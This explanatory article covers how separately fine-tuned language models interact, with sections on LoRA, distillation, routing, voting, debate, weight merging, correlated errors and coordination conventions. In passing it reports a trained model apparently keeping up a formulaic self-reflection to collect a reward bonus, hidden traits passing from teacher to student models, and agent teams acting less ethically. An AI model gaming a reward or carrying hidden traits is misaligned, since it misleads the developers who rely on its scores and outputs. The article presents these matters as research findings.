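# Interactions among separately fine-tuned AI models

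## How separately tuned models come to interact

Separately fine-tuned AI models are language models that began as general-purpose systems and were then trained further, independently of one another, for different tasks or at different companies. They interact whenever the output of one affects what another produces or learns. This can happen inside products, as when one model drafts a report and another checks it, or during training, as when one model writes the examples another learns from or grades its answers.

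### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The largest models have more than a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of training experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but isn't specialized for a particular task.

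Fine-tuning is further training that changes a pretrained model's weights for a task, role or style. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts $x_i$ with good responses $y_i$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that those responses become more probable. In the notation of *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

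which is small when the model gives every response in the collection a high probability. Reinforcement learning needs no collection of good responses. The model generates its own answers, a reward function scores each one with a single number, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. The score can stand for correctness, clarity or obedience to a set of rules, as *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) notes. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning after it.

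Full fine-tuning may alter every weight in the model, which is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a small trainable correction to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many. The trained matrices together make up an adapter, and one server can keep a single base model in memory with many adapters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium supervised datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, but fell behind once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity.

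Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for training adapters for the language model on a phone or laptop. Each adapter took up about 160 MB, and Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and 5,000 or more for a complex one. Apple has since discontinued the toolkit for its newer operating systems.

### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves alone

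Fine-tuning normally keeps a model's architecture the same, but how many of the weights change depends on the method. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each training stage. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

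Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that a fixed tolerance can over- or under-count changes in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which developers commonly store these models. With a measure suited to the format, it still found that reinforcement learning changed fewer weights, though one model in the comparison kept only 36.3% of its weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning changed fewer weights. Rounding partly explains this, because bfloat16 loses any update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning's low learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, keep most updates below that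 threshold. Many of the "unchanged" weights therefore probably received updates that were lost to rounding. A small number of changed weights also doesn't imply a small change in behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason through hard problems, kept 86% of its base model's weights.

Fine-tuning can also damage skills the developer didn't mean to change, which researchers call forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned BERT, a small, older language model, on several tasks in sequence. Performance on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 points under LoRA, but LoRA also finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. In the GPT-2 experiments in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), however, full fine-tuning at a suitably low learning rate could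 beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. Someone assembling a group of tuned models therefore can't tell from the tuning method alone what each one has lost, and has to test for it.

### Four ways one model can affect another

Suppose a lender wants to answer customers' questions about loans and builds three specialists, meaning models fine-tuned for one task or role. It trains the solver by reinforcement learning on financial problems, with a reward for the correct final figure. It trains the critic on worked solutions in which people have marked the errors, and the writer on clear letters to customers. The lender then sets up each specialist as an agent, a model that acts over several steps, usually with a memory and tools such as a calculator. Several agents that exchange messages or share work form a multi-agent system, or a group for short.

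Separately tuned models can interact by exchanging messages, which change their outputs without changing their weights. Suppose a lender's customer asks how much interest she will pay on £10,000 at 6% a year, repaid in equal monthly instalments over five years. The solver model takes 6% of £10,000 and multiplies it by five to get £3,000. The critic model replies that interest is charged only on the balance still owing. The solver recalculates, getting instalments of £193.33 and total interest of about £1,600, and the writer model puts the result in a letter. The critic's message worked because it became part of the text from which the solver generated its next answer. If the lender clears the conversation, the solver is as likely as before to make the same mistake with the next customer. A memory file could carry the correction forward, but only as text that the solver has to read each time.

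Microsoft sells a system of this kind in Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that compiles long reports. In its Critique mode, OpenAI's GPT writes the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. The reviewing model checks the sources, the completeness of the report and whether each key claim has a citation, then produces an improved version. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, gauravanand (2026) reported Microsoft's results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks graded against rubrics. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points above the best system in the benchmark's original paper. It also scored higher than Researcher running on a single model, by 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis and 2.58 for factual accuracy.

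Microsoft made these measurements itself, and the grader, GPT-5.2, came from the same developer as the drafting model. Microsoft published no comparison in which GPT reviewed its own draft, so some of the gain may come from having a second pass, whichever model makes it.

**Training text.** The lender now wants the writer to handle simple loans without help, so it has the solver produce 5,000 worked solutions and fine-tunes the writer on them. The solver is the teacher, the writer is the student, and the solutions are synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model. This time the effect would last even if the lender switched the solver off, because the writer's weights have changed. If some of the solutions contain the mistaken £3,000 method, the writer may learn it and keep using it, with no critic to check its answers before they reach the customer. A student can even acquire traits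 of its teacher that no reader could find in the data.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has connected models through both messages and training text in one product. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialist model that searches a codebase for a larger coding agent. Cognition trained this model, SWE-grep, by reinforcement learning and then distilled it, which means training a second model to reproduce its output. The second model, SWE-grep-mini, is smaller and faster, and Cognition trained it further by reinforcement learning.

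When the product is running, the specialist sends the main agent only a list of files and line numbers. Pan and colleagues avoided written summaries because a fast model's wrong conclusion could mislead the stronger model that reads it, and because a list is easy to score against a known answer. Their score weights precision (how much of what the specialist returns is relevant) above recall (how much of the relevant code it finds), because they found that irrelevant code in the main agent's input did more harm than missing code. In tests on a sample of difficult programming tasks, with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as the main model, the agent completed as many tasks with the specialist as without it, in much less time.

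The critic can also help train the solver by scoring its attempts. The solver tries each problem many times, and reinforcement learning uses the critic's scores as rewards. This conveys far less information than giving the solver text to imitate. Thinking Machines estimates that, when answers run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning absorbs about a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning. In one of its mathematics runs, with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, training conveyed perhaps 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Even so, the scores can steadily push the solver in one direction. If the critic gives higher scores to longer workings, the solver's workings will tend to get longer, whether or not they get more accurate.

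The lender might also train the critic on the solver's latest mistakes. That would be mutual training, in which models' outputs or grades change the weights of other models in the same set.

**Control of the training run.** Finally, an agent can do the job of the engineer who trains another model. It picks the data, sets the learning rate, starts the run and decides which saved version to keep. The lender could hand the writer's next round of training to the critic, which would then shape the result even if every training example came from a person. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built such an agent and gave it ten hours and one graphics processor to improve each of four small base models.

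In practice, a model with this kind of control may also write the training data. *PostTrainBench* (2026), the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used, records a run in which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, on health questions. Opus made up patients' questions, including one about a few days of headaches, and wrote the answers for Gemma to learn from. By contrast, the agent in *Pioneer Agent* (2026) dropped training labels from outside models, reasoning that their style clashed with the small model's own output, and went back to labels that the small model had generated.

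### Planned and unplanned interaction

The lender's three specialists interact because somebody designed them to. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes another planned group, a virtual laboratory built by James Zou of Stanford University, in which a professor agent coordinates student agents while a critic agent looks for mistakes in all the agents' work. The designer of a planned group knows which models are in it, can keep every message, and can throw out a bad batch of synthetic data before it reaches a student model.

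Models also interact without anyone planning it. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people watch, opened in January 2026 and drew around 200,000 verified agents, each sent there by its own user. It is a poor place to study how models affect each other, because people wrote some of the most alarming posts and steered many of the agents. Still, Ming Li of the University of Maryland found that votes and comments did not change the agents over time, which is roughly what one would expect when agents exchange messages and nobody retrains them.

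Unplanned interaction through training is harder to see. Say the lender publishes its writer model's letters on a help page, and a year later another company collects that page, with billions of others, to pretrain a new model. The new model then learns from the writer model's text, though neither company intended it. When several generations of models each learn partly from the text of the last, rare content can drop out. Apple lists both publicly available information and synthetic data among the materials for its 2026 models. Apple chose to include the synthetic data, but the public text may also include pages that a model wrote, and a developer cannot reliably tell which.

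### Copies, shared bases and different bases

Results about interacting models often depend on how closely the models are related. Copies of one model have identical weights and differ only in their instructions, tools or conversation so far. *TrainExplorer* (2026), another system for automated training, has agents for planning, ideas, building and criticism, all running on GLM-5.2. The lender could also instruct one model to act as solver, critic and writer in turn, but the critic might then share any misconception the solver has about interest.

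Two specialists share a base if they started from the same weights. The lender's three specialists would share one if each were an adapter on the same base model. When specialists share a base, each weight in one has a counterpart in the others, so an engineer can compare or average the models weight by weight. An adapter also works only with the base it was made for, which is why Apple told app developers to train a new one for every version of its system model. Hidden traits also seem to pass from a teacher model to a student model much more readily when the two share a base.

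The weights of models with different bases, such as GPT and Claude in Microsoft's product, don't correspond to each other, and in most systems the models exchange only text and scores. They are less likely to make the same mistakes, which is the usual argument for mixing them. On a test of formal logic, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that a group of agents running different models beat an equal number of agents all running the best single model.

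The terms used in the literature can blur these distinctions. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Entropy-Based Understanding Assessment* (2026) calls a system heterogeneous if at least two of its agents use different underlying language models. Whether three adapters on one base would qualify depends on what counts as a different model, so a finding about "heterogeneous" groups may or may not apply to the lender's. Knowing who developed the models isn't enough to tell whether they share a base either. Apple says its 2026 models had a common initial foundation, but they range from a 3-billion-parameter model to server models with quite different architectures, so they cannot match weight for weight. Two companies that have never been in contact share a base if both fine-tuned the same freely downloadable model.

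## Choosing between one model and several specialists

A lender with a solver, a critic and a writer could instead spend the same money on one strong general model. To choose, it has to test both options on the same requests with the same budget, and decide how to measure that budget. Every member of a team reads the task and the other members' messages, so a team can read several times as much as a single model even if it writes no more. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found in a pilot that a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If they had matched total tokens, most of the team's budget would have gone to rereading its prompts, so they matched the tokens each system wrote and reported the reading costs separately.

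The comparison should also give the single model the same budget as the team. The simplest way to use that budget is to run the model several times on the same question and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Yang and Shi cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than five samples from one model and cost up to ten times as much. If the lender's specialists can't beat five attempts by a general model, their separate training probably isn't worth paying for.

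### Ways to combine specialists

**Routing** sends each request to one specialist. It needs a router, usually a small classifier or another language model, that can predict from the request alone which specialist will do best. Each request takes one routing decision and one answer. Suppose each specialist is right on 90% of requests in its own field and 60% of other requests, while a general model is right on 80% of all requests. Routing beats the general model only if the router picks the right specialist more than two thirds of the time.

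A **pipeline** passes the work from one specialist to the next, as when the solver's figures go to the critic and then to the writer. The lender pays for every step, and the customer waits for all of them to finish. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, fail independently and never repair an earlier mistake, the pipeline succeeds on only 0.9³, or 72.9%, of requests. A critic can repair earlier mistakes, but it raises the success rate only if it fixes more answers than it spoils.

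In a **vote**, every member answers the same request and the most common answer wins. The members can run at the same time, so the wait is short, but the lender pays for all of them. Their answers must be comparable, so three models can vote on a total such as £1,600 but hardly on the wording of a letter. The designer also needs a rule for ties. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) combines three models that judge how well products match a search, and when all three disagree, it takes the label with the highest average probability. This rule works only if the models expose their probabilities, which many commercial models don't.

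**Debate** lets the members see each other's answers before the group settles on one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested a version in which two debaters answer separately and criticise each other, then a final model call chooses an answer based on the answers and criticisms. This takes at least five calls, and the later ones have to read the earlier outputs. Debate helps if a correct argument is more likely to change a model's answer than an incorrect one.

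**Merging** combines the weights of specialists that share a base, so that only one model has to run. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix in the base and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the same matrix in two specialists, an engineer can compute

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \lambda_1(W_1 - W_0) + \lambda_2(W_2 - W_0),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much of each specialist's change to keep. Setting both to one half gives the plain average. Merging costs almost nothing to try and adds nothing to the price of a request, but the changes can cancel. If one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in the solver and 0.46 in the writer, the average is 0.51, and most of what either specialist learned at that weight is gone. The engineer has to test the merged model on both jobs, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others.

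With LoRA adapters the engineer should average the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, since those are the actual corrections to the base. Averaging the thin matrices separately gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1),$$

and the last two terms mix halves of different adapters that never trained together.

### Why the members' errors must differ

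If three models are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. If the three always fail together, the vote is right only 70% of the time, so the two extra models add cost without improving accuracy. If they behave as one model on half the questions and independently on the other half, the vote is right 74.2% of the time, the average of the two figures. Adding more such models could raise this to 85% at most, because the vote would still be right only 70% of the time on the half where they behave as one.

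Voting also lowers accuracy where the models are usually wrong. If three independent models are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general formula. For $N$ models that are each right with probability $p$, and whose successes have an average pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of the share that are right is

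$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If $N$ models each have error rate $p$ and their errors are independent, the variance of the share that are wrong shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. If each pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance shrinks only towards $p(1-p)\rho$. Models that are right or wrong together on half the questions, and independently on the rest, have a correlation of 0.5. Three of them reduce the variance as much as 1.5 independent models would, and no number of them reduces it more than two independent models would.

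How accurate a very large vote can get also depends on the form that the correlation takes. In the model behind *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a difficulty common to all the models combines with noise particular to each one, and a model errs when its total falls below a threshold. For models that are wrong 30% of the time, an unlimited vote is wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.3)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

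where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the models' totals. At $\rho = 0.5$ that comes to about 23%, so even unlimited voters would be right only 77% of the time.

With a fixed computing budget, each extra voter also leaves less computation for the others. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) assumes that, over a limited range, an agent's performance grows as a power $\beta$ of the computation it gets. Splitting the budget among $n$ agents then multiplies each one's signal by $n^{-\beta}$, while averaging $n$ independent signals strengthens the result by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Under those assumptions, splitting helps only if $\beta$ is below one half. If the agents' errors have correlation $\rho$, the gain from averaging can't exceed $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ (1.41 when $\rho = 0.5$), while the loss from splitting keeps growing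 with $n$.

### How often models make the same mistake

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

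Voting works poorly when models choose the same wrong answer. If two of three models do so, they outvote the one that is right, whereas two different wrong answers produce a tie that a good rule might still resolve correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors probably weren't the only reason for the vote's lower score, because the weaker models' votes counted as much as the best one's.

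Related models can vote as a bloc. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images by having them vote. Five came from one family, Qwen2.5-VL. The vote scored 86.70%, only 0.41 points above the best model. The study also examined a set of questions, 2.5% of the total, chosen because the majority got them wrong. The vote therefore scored zero on these by definition, while the best model got most of them right. Models from the same family supplied much of the wrong majority.

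Some of this agreement comes from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got "wrong", including one on which all 37 gave the same answer and six on which 36 did. In at least some of these cases, the question was flawed. The rates above therefore probably overstate how often models share a real mistake, though bad answer keys seem unlikely to explain the gap between 60% and 33%.

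A router doesn't need a majority of specialists to be right, so correlated errors hurt it less, but it still fails when every specialist fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) calls this limit the co-failure ceiling. In *Hidden Clones*, a perfect selector would have scored 95.06%, and about two thirds of its advantage over the best model came from choosing the right model for each individual question. Nobody has such a selector, because it would have to know which answer is right. The lender can still compute what a perfect selector would score on a set of marked questions, and if that score is barely above the best single model's, no router will be worth building.

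### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Members of an independent team worked alone, and a last step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team an orchestrator handed out the work and checked it. Members of a decentralised team debated with each other, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and discussion among the members. These were the average success rates:

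| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Best team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

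The average change across all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but there was a large gain in finance and a large loss in Minecraft. The financial questions split into independent parts, so one agent could read the news and regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. The small differences in the two software rows mean little because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks there.

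Kim, Gu and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb, that a team stops paying once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the mean. The effect is zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the second coefficient held fixed, that would put the crossing anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the mean to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient also loses its statistical significance once the analysis allows for the results coming from only six benchmarks. In the table, three kinds of task fall below 45% for a single agent, and the best team gained 28 points on one, 3 on another and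 almost nothing on the third.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared a single agent with a team of three: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and a policy adviser. All three ran on the same model, and the team's token limit was four times what the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation. The team did worse in 12 of 13 combinations of model and company and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 points in their main analysis. In the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, and where the rule predicts a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team matched the single agent in the second of these but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens.

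Tran and Kiela compared one model with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving each system the same allowance of reasoning tokens. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single model scored 41.8% with 1,000 tokens, and the best team, the debaters, scored 38.8%. With only 100 tokens the debaters led by 37.0% to 29.0%, though neither system could reason usefully at that length. With 10,000 tokens the best team came within half a point of the single model. Teams did better in some cases, such as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, where debate scored 47.0% at 5,000 tokens and the single model scored 41.9%. A prompt that got the single model to think for longer raised its score to 45.5%, closing most of that gap.

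When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps clearly beat the single model, but at 30% the single model was still ahead. A lender whose agents read garbled scans might therefore benefit from a team, even if that benefit wouldn't show up in tests with clean questions.

These three comparisons are only partial evidence about specialists, because none included members fine-tuned for their roles. The members were general models with different instructions, and such instructions may add very little. In one team design examined by *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), the team scored 53.40% when its members had expert roles and 54.41% when they were all plain assistants. Training a model on thousands of financial problems changes it more than telling it that it is a financial expert. Success rates also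 don't measure how a group behaves, and some teams do better on a task while acting less ethically.

### Where teams lose

Teams of agents often divide work unnecessarily. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a single agent made a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent did anything useful, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Across all the benchmarks, centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

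Information also gets lost in messages. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single model can read, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising a document can't add information about the answer. The inequality has limited force in practice, though, because it compares the best possible reader of the whole document with the best possible reader of the summary. A real model may overlook what matters in a long document, and a specialist may pick it out.

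On the harder questions in that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right and the step-by-step team was wrong in 124 cases, while the reverse was true in 72. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team reached the correct answer in its written reasoning but did not give it as its final answer.

A badly designed handover can do more damage than any loss of detail. In Yang and Shi's team, the orchestrator gave orders to the database agent without seeing the definitions of that agent's tools. Only about a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. Some named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent refused or diverted many others. When the orchestrator was shown the definitions in a small trial, the share rose to 13 of 18. Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment with this change, so some of the 28-point loss may be due to the original design rather than to using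 a team.

Conversations that ran out of budget accounted for 74% of the loss. The policy adviser was meant partly to prevent wrongful changes to customers' records, but these only fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, a difference that could be chance. The number of conversations that failed because the system never made a required change rose from 126 to 268.

Independent teams have no agent to catch the others' mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate from transcripts that errors spread 17.2 times as much in independent teams as in single agents, and 4.4 times as much in centralised teams. These figures measure extra work during a task, but the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

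### A shared base or different bases

Specialists that share a base are cheaper to run and easier to combine, but they are more likely to fail on the same questions, and hidden traits seem to pass between them more easily in training. In the larger dataset of Kim, Garg and colleagues, pairs with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. The figure could well be higher for models with a shared base, because models with the same architecture don't always start from the same weights. Two Meta models, one of which handles images and was apparently built from a related text model, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

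Buying models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors, because accurate models often make the same mistakes even when their developers differ. On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13.5 points. A lender that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get two that fail on the same loans.

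Mixing models didn't reliably help teams of agents either. In 13 web research trials by Kim, Gu and colleagues, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger member. Centralised teams did better when strong models did the work under a weak orchestrator than when weak models worked under a strong one.

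If the lender wants both adapters and variety, it can give related models less weight. Suppose it averages three equally accurate numerical estimates. Two come from specialists that share a base model, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The third model's errors are independent of theirs. The minimum-variance weights in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* would give each related model about 26% and the third about 49%. In a majority vote, the two related models would win whenever they agreed.

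The correlations have to come from the lender's own tasks because they can vary a lot from one task to another. In *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce*, two models with quite different architectures disagreed on 4.1% of examples in one task and 26.8% in another.

### Training one model on a team's transcripts

If a team of models does well but costs too much to run, its transcripts can be used to train a single model. *IMAGINE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model has to plan a trip that meets requirements such as budget, room type and cuisine. The model gets all the information about transport, hotels and restaurants in advance, so the difficulty is meeting every requirement at once. The method produces only one model, whereas in multiagent finetuning several models learn from one another's output and remain separate.

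Zhang and colleagues generated 4,105 new travel requests because the benchmark has only 225 outside its test set. A team of models then planned the trips. DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model, wrote a plan, and two judge models checked its reasoning. If either judge found an error, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash explained the mistakes and corrected the plan. Each transcript joined the original reasoning, the reflection on it and the final plan into one continuous text. If neither judge found an error, the reflection was "No errors". The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on 4,150 of these transcripts.

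They followed this with reinforcement learning on the 225 original requests. For each request the model wrote several plans, and a program gave each a reward $r$. A plan in the wrong format got −1. Otherwise the reward was the share of common-sense requirements met, plus the share of the customer's own requirements met, plus 0.5 if the model had included a reflection or minus 0.5 if it hadn't. A plan that met seven of eight common-sense requirements and four of five of the customer's, with a reflection, would score 0.875 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.175. Training then raised the probability of plans with a high relative score,

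$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

which compares each plan with the others for the same request.

Qwen3-8B initially produced plans that met every requirement for 5.9% of the 1,000 test requests. Fine-tuning on the transcripts raised this to 38.6%, below the team's 45.8% and slightly below the 40% that DeepSeek-R1 scored alone. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.7%.

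So imitating the team accounts for less than half of the final score, and the model overtook the team only after training against a checker. The checker used the benchmark's evaluation code, so the model practised on the same rules later used to grade it, though on different requests. Zhang and colleagues report no run of reinforcement learning without the transcripts, and they never trained the team's members in the same way. They argue that a model with too little fine-tuning would rarely earn a positive reward. That is plausible for a model that starts at 5.9%, but the checker gave partial credit for every requirement, so the model could have learned something even from a poor plan.

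It is also unclear how much the final model depends on the critic's part of the transcripts. The reward included half a point for any reflection, correct or not. As training went on, the plans improved and the reflections more often concluded that there were no errors. The first drafts may have got better, but the reflection may also have become a formality that the model kept up for the half point.

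The lender could use this method for its solver, since a short program can check the total interest on a loan. It has no such program for the writer's letters, so there it could train only on the transcripts. In *IMAGINE*, a model trained only on transcripts did slightly worse than the team it learned from.

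## Getting models that were tuned apart to work together

A lender that keeps its specialist models separate has to make sure they interpret each other's messages correctly. The solver could send the critic an interest rate of six per cent as "6" or as "0.06". Either format works as long as both models use the same one, which makes the choice a convention. If the solver writes "0.06" and the critic reads rates as percentages, the critic will take the rate to be 0.06% and calculate about £15 of interest on the customer's £10,000 loan instead of £1,600.

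The problem is easiest to see in a small game. Two models each pick one of two conventions, and they score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A model that trains with a copy of itself will soon score 1.0, whichever convention it settles on. Now suppose that one developer's training runs settle on the first convention with probability $p$, and another developer's with probability $q$. When their models meet, the average score is

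$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If both developers' runs settle on each convention half the time, the expected score between their models is 0.5. If both favor the same convention, with $p = q = 0.9$, it rises to 0.82. If one developer's runs always settle on the first convention and the other's always settle on the second, it is zero, although every model still scores 1.0 with its own copy. The problem appears only in cross-play, which tests a model with partners from other training runs, and not in self-play, which tests it with its own copy.

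### Training for unfamiliar partners

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied separately trained agents that meet for a single game and can't adjust to each other, which they call zero-shot coordination. They contrast it with ad hoc teamwork, which they trace to a 2010 paper by Stone and colleagues. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins a group it doesn't know, such as a robot joining a football team, and learns about the others as they play. Language-model agents fall between the two, because they can read what a partner has written so far but usually lose it when the conversation ends.

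Hu and colleagues explain their remedy, other-play, with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that trains with its own copy learns to pull one of the nine, but a separately trained partner has probably learned to pull a different one. They match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If both pulled the tenth lever, they would get 0.9 every time.

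Other-play leads them to the tenth lever by changing how they practise. The developer first lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, which here are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. Before each practice game, the program draws a random shuffle for each agent, so one agent's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7. The agents then play and learn from the reward as usual. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now matches its partner only one time in nine. The tenth lever stays where it is under every shuffle, because no other lever pays 0.9, so the agents learn to pull that one. In symbols, self-play looks for strategies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ with the highest average reward $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, while other-play maximises

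$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\bigl(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's strategy after a randomly chosen one.

Hu and colleagues then tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other hints. Agents that train together can attach private meanings to the hints. In one mismatched pair, one agent took a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard the first card", while the other took it to mean "play the second card". Swapping the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so other-play shuffled the colours during training. For each method, the researchers trained 12 agents and tested each one with itself and with the other 11. The highest possible score was 25.

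| Training method | Score with itself | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

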